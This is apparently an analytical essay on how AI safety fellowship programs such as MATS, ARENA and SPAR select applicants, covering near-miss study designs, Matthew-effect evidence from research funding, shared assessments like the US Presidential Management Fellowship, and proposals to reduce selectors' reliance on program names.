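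The post doesn't include the spread of the ratings, so it's unclear how well the first ratings predicted the later ones. If both sets had a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them would be only about 0.06, hardly better than guessing. If both had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would be about 0.58, and the first impression would be quite useful.

The researcher also pointed out that the first ratings were reconstructed years later. People who know how a career turned out tend to remember having predicted it, so the real first impressions may have been less accurate than these ratings. On the other hand, each first rating was based on a single meeting, while admissions teams see test results, written work and references. The same person gave both ratings, so they can't show whether two selectors would agree. The ratings are good evidence that one experienced researcher misjudged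 some excellent people, but they don't measure how accurate fellowship admissions are.

Other evidence suggests that selectors are poor at predicting which of the people they admit will do well. In MATS's data, applications explained at most a third of the differences in mentors' ratings. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programs, which train doctors to be scientists, and found that no measure from the applications predicted how students performed or where they later worked, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths.

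Selection could still explain why graduates do well, because these comparisons include only people who got in. An admissions team that can't rank its 100 best applicants may be able to tell them from the other 2,000. Applicants also select themselves. MATS concludes from its studies of admissions that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it scores them. Someone who spends 22 hours on an application already differs from most people with the same degree.

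### Comparing people on either side of the line

Uncertain judgements do have one advantage for researchers. If an admissions team can barely distinguish its 60th choice from its 61st, those two people are a fair test of what a place is worth. The auditor proposed using them in what statisticians call a regression discontinuity design, the method behind the exit-exam study of high school diplomas. For an AI safety program, it would work roughly like this:

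1. The program retrieves the scores from a past round and finds the line between offers and rejections. It needs the applicants' consent, or another legal basis, because they gave their data for a different purpose.
2. Before anyone looks at the results, the researchers publish what they will count as success. The auditor suggests working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
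3. They take the people just above and just below the line and check that the two groups had similar experience when they applied.
4. Someone who doesn't know which group each person belongs to looks up what everyone is doing now, using public profiles and papers. Nobody has to answer a survey.
5. The researchers compare the success rates. With enough people, they can also plot success against score on each side of the line and measure the jump at the cut-off, which allows for higher scorers doing slightly better in any case.

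Evaluators should compare all applicants who received offers, including those who declined, with those who were rejected. If they counted only the people who enrolled, they would leave out an applicant who declined a fellowship because a company had hired them.

Programs already have much of the data they would need for a near-miss study. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* matched fellows' applications to a 584-entry record of their papers. A near-miss study would need the same record for rejected applicants.

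A small study wouldn't settle much, though. Suppose 70 per cent of those just above the line succeed and 50 per cent of those just below it. With n people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n).

| People on each side | Measured difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points | −4 to 44 |
| 100 | 20 points | 7 to 33 |
| 300 | 20 points | 12 to 28 |

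With 30 people on each side, the margin of error is 24 points, so the result would be consistent with both a large effect on careers and no effect. With 300 on each side, the margin is about 8 points, which would usually still be too wide to detect a true effect of 5 points.

No program has 300 fellows close to the admission cutoff in one round. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, so the auditor would pool data from many programs. Ten programs, each with 30 applicants on either side of the cutoff, would be enough for the last row of the table. The result would be an average across programs, so it couldn't show whether MATS did better than ARENA.

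A pooled study could also underestimate a fellowship's effect, because rejected applicants often get into another program. Suppose a fellowship raises people's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, and half of those it narrowly rejects attend another that is just as good. The rejected group's success rate would then be 60 per cent, and the measured effect would be 10 points, half the true one. Researchers would need to record which programs the rejected applicants attended, and someone who applied to several could be in both the accepted and rejected groups.

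### Which applicants the comparison misses

The cut-off isn't always arbitrary. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that it sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, so it might take 15 people when it has room for 25. They still expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. MATS has no single cut-off, so the natural comparison there would be between people who got an offer from a stream and people on that stream's waiting list.

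A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only borderline applicants. The ML4Good contributor thought that a camp's three best participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that the camp is really for those three. Outstanding applicants are never narrowly rejected, so a near-miss study can't show how admission affects them.

The auditor replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference for applicants near the admission cutoff. That is plausible for getting a first job but less so for founding an organisation, where meeting the right people at the right time could matter a lot. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and Kidd attributes the remark to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo. If Hobbhahn is right, that one case could matter more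 than a small average effect on a whole cohort. A near-miss study is much better suited to deciding whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60 than to deciding whether the program should exist.

### What a narrow win did for Dutch scientists

Nobody has yet published such a comparison for AI safety programs, but *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) makes one for Dutch research grants. The main Dutch research funder gives some recent PhDs a grant of €250,000, and every winner in a competition has a higher score than every loser. The paper compares the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers, who had almost the same scores.

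Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from later grants as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. Winning also raised the chance of being a full professor 10 to 16 years later from 19 to 28 per cent. But the winners showed no similar jump in publications or citations, so the first grant doesn't seem to have made them measurably better scientists.

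Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for the next grant up. Of all narrow winners, 59 per cent later applied and 26 per cent won. Of all narrow losers, 40 per cent applied and 10 per cent won. The success rate among those who applied was therefore about 44 per cent for winners and 25 per cent for losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won. On that rough calculation, applying less often explains about five percentage points of the 16-point gap.

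Bol and colleagues suggest that the earlier award impressed reviewers, but also that winners may have had more time to write a good proposal. Later researchers repeated the comparison with 14 grant programmes from six funders in Europe and North America and found a much smaller gap, with 20 per cent of narrow winners getting later funding, against 18 per cent of narrow losers. In their statistical model of nearly 110,000 applications, earlier winners applied again more often but did not get better scores from reviewers. The Dutch gap may therefore be unusually large, and the evidence that rejection discourages people is stronger than the evidence that reviewers favour past winners. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study of medical grants, also found that winners went on to raise more research money. Their other academic results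 were no different overall, although women who won gained more citations than women who didn't.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) raises the opposite possibility, that failure strengthens people or screens out the less determined. The later researchers did find that, among people who applied again, losers had more highly cited work than winners. But they thought this was probably because losers with highly cited work were more likely to apply again. Anyone who studies AI safety programs by following only the rejected applicants who kept trying could likewise mistake a difference in who reapplied for a benefit of rejection.

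### How a credential can create the success it predicts

Suppose two equally good applicants compete for the last place in a fellowship. The one who gets it leaves with a mentor's letter and a familiar name on their CV, which help with the next application, and that success helps with the one after. *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares this process to compound interest. The other applicant may give up. LawrenceC had spoken to several people who abandoned AI safety after MATS or another program turned them down. If only the first applicant is a researcher five years later, the admissions team will appear to have picked the better candidate, even though the two were equally good when they applied.

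Selectors who look at such records will trust the credential more, which will make the next set of records look even better. This can happen even if the program and the employers act reasonably.

In a near-miss study, this process could look like a benefit of the program. Imagine there are 30 fellows and 30 near misses, and 18 in each group would get jobs if employers ignored the fellowship. If employers favour fellows and give them three of the near misses' jobs, 21 fellows and 15 near misses are hired. Those are the success rates of 70 and 50 per cent in the earlier example, but the total is still 36 hires, so the fellowship has not added any researchers. Junior candidates probably outnumber new posts, so some of any measured difference is likely to come from fellows taking jobs that near misses would have got. The damage rejection does to near misses' confidence would also widen the gap.

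Senior researchers' opinions of applicants are often less firm than the applicants fear. One reader of *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* wrote that they almost never form a confident negative view of someone after one meeting, and expect people to change a lot in a year or two. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead METR, told LawrenceC that she had probably failed a machine-learning bootcamp's coding test by its usual standard. She attended anyway, programmed alongside people with excellent reputations, and found that she wasn't much slower than some of them. A stricter admissions team would have rejected her and might never have discovered its mistake.

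A lottery could help separate the effects of teaching and reputation. One reader of the audit suggested drawing lots among applicants whom a program can't reliably rank, and giving the losers a certificate saying they were good enough. If a program gave the certificate to a random half of the losers, comparing the two halves would show the effect of the credential alone, at least if employers took the certificate as seriously as a place in the program. Comparing the fellows with the losers who got certificates would show what attending added.

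Kidd opposed randomising admissions at MATS. Its mentors are unpaid volunteers who want the best fellows they can get, its most important results take six to 18 months to appear, and Kidd thought very powerful AI would arrive too soon to risk a weaker cohort. These objections are strongest against a lottery for every place. A lottery for only the last ten places would hardly affect the mentors, but each group would be so small that learning anything would require many rounds or many cooperating programs.

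## What could make selectors rely less on earlier programs?

Selectors look at program names because reading one takes a second, while reading a research proposal takes much longer. Most proposed changes would either give selectors what someone else has already learned about an applicant or make it easier to look at the applicant's own work. Several would create a new credential, which could still be an improvement if it is more informative than the old one or easier to get.

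### Reports and trials

Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted fellows to leave with a structured evaluation, in which the mentor judges research taste, speed, communication and independence separately. A recruiter who now sees only "MATS, summer 2026" on a CV would also learn how well that person did there. Good fellows whose mentors know few employers would benefit most. Fellows who did little would be worse off, because recruiters currently can't tell that from the program's name. People whom no program admitted would lack this credential too.

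It would also work only if mentors were honest. A mentor who wants a fellow to find a job may be as tempted to overpraise as any professor. MATS mentors already tend to give a fellow similar scores for everything, so four separate scores on a form might all reflect one overall opinion. Printing each mentor's usual score on the form would help, since an 8 from someone who normally gives 6 is better than a 9 from someone who normally gives 9. But many mentors supervise only one or two fellows per round, so it would take years to find out what they normally give.

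The employers who suggested four-week hiring trials may have been optimistic in expecting to see four or five times as many people. Cutting a program from four or five months to four weeks would achieve that, but cutting one from three months would only triple the number, unless each supervisor also took more people at a time. If Anthropic had taken five times as many people in autumn 2025, it would have had 160 places for at least 2,000 applicants. It would still have rejected at least 92 per cent of them based on their written applications, and program names could have influenced who got a trial.

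Work trials should help people who do good work but have unusual CVs. They would be hard on anyone who can't take four weeks off from a job or who needs a visa. They also leave little time to learn, so employers might favour candidates who arrive fully trained, which would be a reason to do ARENA first. If trials became common, candidates would probably list the well-known ones on their CVs whether or not they got the job.

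### Letters and shared tests

One fellow got into MATS after several other fellowships had rejected them, and later proposed that programs write letters for strong applicants they can't take. Each letter would list the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, give the actual reason for the rejection and recommend that other fellowships fast-track the applicant. The program would include the applicant's answers to its questions. It would write only for people it was willing to vouch for, so the letter would mean more than a polite rejection.

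If each letter took half an hour, MATS's staff could have written one for everyone on the summer 2026 waiting list in about 32 hours, and this might have saved other programs much more time than that. The letters would most help applicants who almost got in, who currently have nothing to show for it. A letter would be a fairly good credential, since the last person admitted and the first person rejected hardly differ. Other rejected applicants might do worse than now if selectors came to expect a letter from anyone who had applied to MATS.

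The next program would be wise to use such a letter only to let an applicant skip its first round of screening, so that its final decision stays independent of MATS's. The fellow thought only the big programs (MATS, Astra and Anthropic's) could make the letters normal practice.

The same fellow wanted programs to publish more about the people they accept, including any earlier fellowships. Good applicants who wrongly think they have no chance might then apply. However, if most of the accepted people had done SPAR, readers could conclude that they needed it too.

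MATS and Astra already share some information. Someone who applied to both for 2026 reported that Astra accepted the coding test score and the two references from the MATS application. Reusing the score saved two of the 17.5 hours that the Astra application would otherwise have taken, and the referees had to write only once. Sharing scores also lets people who taught themselves to code show their skill to several programs with one test.

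But this particular test barely predicted how mentors rated MATS fellows, and programs that share a poor test will make the same mistakes. Sharing scores also means that one bad result can count against an applicant twice, and sometimes the software is at fault. The fellow who proposed the letters once had a timed, monitored test cancelled without explanation, and could submit an application only because they had recorded their own screen. Programs that share a score should probably let applicants retake the test.

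A widely shared test score would quickly become a credential, and people would practise for the test as they do for university entrance exams. Still, far more people can spare two hours for a test than five weeks for ARENA.

### Talent Commons

Kairos, which runs SPAR, has a more ambitious plan for sharing information through Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants. Kairos has raised $50 million from the funder Coefficient Giving for two years of work that includes this project. It is testing the database with several field-building organisations in the United States and expects to add many more soon. It hopes the database will become the usual place to find people for jobs and programs. Kairos could later add a single application form for research programs and a system for tracking what programs achieve.

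Organisations currently share applicants' details by hand. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, describes recruiting for Frame, a program for communicators. Singh had to find a contact at an organisation such as BlueDot, ask for its list of applicants who had agreed to share their details, search it and copy out the promising names. Those people then had to answer some of the same basic questions again on Frame's form. Singh built a prototype of a better tool in a weekend, and a reader replied that Talent Commons was nearly the same idea. Another reader suggested an existing directory run by High Impact Professionals.

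Many referrals depend on personal contact. Kairos advertised in mid-2026 for a *Head of Talent Operations*, whose tasks include making sure that good matches no longer depend on "whether someone thinks to ask Neav", the organisation's co-director. According to the advertisement, programs such as MATS, GovAI and Horizon would use a database to find people from each other's pools.

Talent Commons could make program names less important, depending on what the organisations put into it. If profiles include work samples, interview results or mentors' comments, a recruiter could find a strong person whom MATS rejected. Profiles that mainly list programs will just let recruiters search for the famous ones faster. Kairos didn't specify in its announcement which of these the database will hold.

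Kairos describes the database as "consent-first". Candidates will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it and opt out at any time. That is much fairer than the current practice of discussing candidates in private without telling them what was said. But a mentor who knows that the candidate will read a comment is likely to soften it and save the frank version for a phone call. Consent also means less when the organisation asking for it is about to decide on the person's application. And if nearly everyone joins, recruiters may suspect that the few who opt out have something to hide.

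Rejected applicants and graduates of lesser-known programs will probably benefit, but an experienced accountant who has never applied to anything in the field won't have a profile. If employers start searching the database before they advertise a job, having a profile will become a credential, and the obvious way to get a profile will be to apply to a program.

A single application form would save applicants a lot of time, but they would probably apply to more programs. SPAR's applications have already risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. It expects to accept well over 500 people this round, so the acceptance rate may be only a little above 8 per cent, compared with around 18 per cent in autumn 2025. But shared records could finally show how many different people apply to the field's programs each year.

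### One assessment for many agencies

A person interviewed about moving into AI safety suggested the US government's Presidential Management Fellowship as a model for the field. Applicants took one assessment, and many agencies recognised the result. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, chose among the applicants. President Carter created the scheme in 1977 for people trained in public management. It later accepted advanced degrees in any subject, and it ran for almost fifty years.

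OPM's *Assessment Process* describes two online tests, which took at most two hours in total. In one, applicants answered questions about their own behaviour, and in the other they judged possible responses to situations at work. People who did well had a half-hour telephone interview with a panel. OPM was looking for general qualities such as reasoning, flexibility and attention to detail, and applicants needed no special training for the tests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, OPM set no minimum grade and did not consider letters of recommendation.

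Successful applicants, called finalists, had 12 months to find a two-year post. OPM's *Value Proposition and Overview* told agencies they could advertise to finalists all year and search a shared database of their CVs. Agencies could still choose whom to hire. The table combines OPM's figures for 2021 to 2023 with those in OPM (2024) for the class of 2024. The applicant numbers are minimums, so the percentages are slightly too high.

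| Year | Applicants | Finalists | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,800 | 551 | 8% |
| 2022 | 8,000 | 1,100 | 14% |
| 2023 | 10,000 | 850 | 9% |
| 2024 | 7,000 | 825 | 12% |

On average, only about half the finalists found a post, though OPM's *2024 Finalist Info Session* (2024) gives a rate of 55 to 60 per cent. After the two-year fellowship, agencies gave a permanent or fixed-term job to 99.3 per cent of the fellows who wanted one. So nearly all the selection took place before fellows started work, an even larger share than in Anthropic's fellowship.

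Applicants to the scheme still needed an advanced degree, and being a finalist was itself a credential. But they didn't need a contact inside an agency, and one assessment let them try for posts at around 30 agencies. People who did badly in such tests lost that route into all 30, though they could still apply for ordinary federal jobs.

AI safety would struggle to copy this because the fellowship served one employer. The agencies shared a framework of pay and hiring rules, and OPM could set the standard and charge them $8,000 per fellow. No one can make Anthropic, a small charity and the British government accept the same test result. These organizations also look for different things in applicants. A general reasoning test would be poor evidence of research taste, but it might help fill operations and program management jobs, where applicants' experience varies too much for recruiters to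 compare easily.

Even federal agencies have been reluctant to rely on each other's judgement of candidates. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, published by the Federation of American Scientists and written by a former White House budget office employee, describes pooled hiring, in which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) or one agency assesses candidates and other agencies hire from the resulting list. The practice had successes, such as when OPM and seven agencies hired about 5,000 people for infrastructure work. But agencies often didn't trust screening they hadn't run, and some assessed the candidates two or three times, which took more work than recruiting on their own. Others asked for candidates and then hired hardly any. Many hiring managers never heard that a list existed.

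The article recommends having agencies' own experts help design the assessment and getting firm commitments to hire before advertising the jobs. Programs and employers in AI safety could do the same. Anthropic's researchers would have more reason to trust a shared test if some of them had written the questions. The commitments might be harder to get, because many safety organisations hire only a few people at a time.

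The White House ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows Program in February 2025. OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) argues that agencies already had their own ways to recruit and assess people, and estimates that closing the program would save about $1.8 million a year. OPM didn't claim that the program's assessment had picked the wrong people, and it still runs other kinds of shared recruitment. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that they could hire from 3,529 qualified candidates through these schemes.

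### Looking at people's work

Selectors could also give more weight to applicants' published work than to the programs they have attended. Anyone can publish an experiment or a policy memo without getting into a program first. But the author usually does the work unpaid, without knowing whether a selector will read it, while someone on a full-time fellowship may get a stipend, a mentor and computing power for the same work. A move towards public work would therefore help people with savings and free evenings more than people with children or a second job.

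One career changer also pointed out that a field that demands this much self-direction may be selecting for people who would rather not be employees. Public work can turn into a credential too, because selectors who are short of time may count an applicant's posts, or check how many readers liked them, without reading any.

A paid work test avoids much of this unfairness. For its talent post, Kairos planned a short form and a 15-minute call, then a paid take-home task of one and a half to three hours and, near the end, a paid trial of three or four days. Paying 30 people $50 an hour for a three-hour task would cost an employer $4,500, which is small compared with the Kairos salary of at least $170,000. Reading the answers could well cost more than that. The employer also has to choose the 30 people, and program names may influence that choice.

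MATS could easily test whether the names of earlier programs raise applicants' grades by having its language model grade each application twice, the second time with those names removed. If some applicants' grades fell, their credentials had been helping them beyond what the rest of the application contributed.

### Direct entry for experienced people

Career changers and others interviewed in 2026 suggested guides that match jobs in industry to similar ones in AI safety, and lists of roles arranged by profession. These would help recruiters judge experience from outside the field and help outsiders see which jobs to try for.

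The interviewees also described hiring practices from other industries. One is to make an offer to the first candidate who meets all the requirements, which would spare people months of further tests. Another is to filter mainly by what an applicant would add that the team doesn't have. The second could greatly reduce the advantage of a familiar program, because a MATS credential is unlikely to add anything new to a team of MATS alumni.

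Direct entry would do little to hurt program graduates' chances at jobs that require long experience, since few graduates have it. But they would face more competition for general operations jobs. Recruiters might also start looking for famous employers such as Google on résumés instead of famous programs such as MATS.

Kairos plans workshops for mid-career people. It thinks short, in-person workshops are the best way it knows to move people who have already been introduced to AI safety into full-time work. A workshop demands far less of a working parent than a three-month fellowship does. But it also has an admissions process, and if employers start looking for it on CVs, experienced people will feel they have to do another program.

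### The case for leaving things alone

All these proposals need time from people who have little to spare. Reading SPAR's 6,000 applications once, at five minutes each, would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Kairos reports that the number of weak applications has grown faster than the number of strong ones. A reviewer who looks first at people from a program that selects well will find strong candidates sooner. Structured evaluations, letters and shared tests would all take more of mentors' and staff members' time before they saved any.

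The alternatives may also be less fair. A recruiter who ignored program names might rely more on famous universities, or on recommendations from friends and colleagues. Programs at least accept applications from strangers. The fellow who proposed the letters was accepted to MATS while living in South Africa, without first having to move to Berkeley and get to know people there.

This is a good reason to let a program's name help an applicant, but a much weaker reason to reject applicants who haven't done a program. A selector with 20 interview slots could keep five for promising applicants without one, and record how they perform. Five people per round are too few to prove much, but the evidence would accumulate over several rounds.
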